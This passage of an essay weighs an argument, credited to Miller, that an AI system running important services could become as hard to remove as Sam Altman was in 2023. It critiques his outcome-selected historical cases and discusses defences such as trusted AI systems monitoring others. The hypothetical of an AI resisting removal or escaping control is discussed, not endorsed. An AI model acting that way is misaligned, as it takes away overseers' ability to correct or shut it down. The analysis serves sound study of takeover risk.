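Miller's most recent case is the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than nine-tenths of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out, because too many people depended on him. Miller expects an AI system that runs important services to be just as hard to remove. The case does show how formal control can fail, but Altman's staff wanted him back. An AI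 system would also need people who were willing to fight for it or could not manage without it.

Miller chose cases in which defences failed, and a commenter replied that they often work. Cancer and parasites have not wiped out large animals, most companies serve their shareholders fairly well, and most governments are not controlled by their own soldiers. The commenter wanted Miller to explain why such defences would fail against AI, and another agreed that covering them would have made the essay stronger. Miller's examples also needed checking. One reader traced his story of a Soviet factory that made giant useless nails to a cartoon in a 1954 satirical magazine.

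As with the famous castaways, a list of cases chosen by their outcome cannot show how often defences fail. Kokotajlo claimed less for his own cases, calling them suggestive but not proof of anything about AI.

Adding cases of successful defence would not give a probability either, because AI may differ from all the cases in important ways. Immune systems have had hundreds of millions of years to adapt to parasites, and shareholders can ask a court to remove a dishonest manager. Both defences work partly because the defender is about as capable as the attacker, or has had a long time to prepare. People may have a similar defence if they can use trustworthy AI systems to watch the others. If they can't tell which systems to trust, they are more like the Aztec court in 1519, which had to decide what to do about Cortés before it understood what he wanted.
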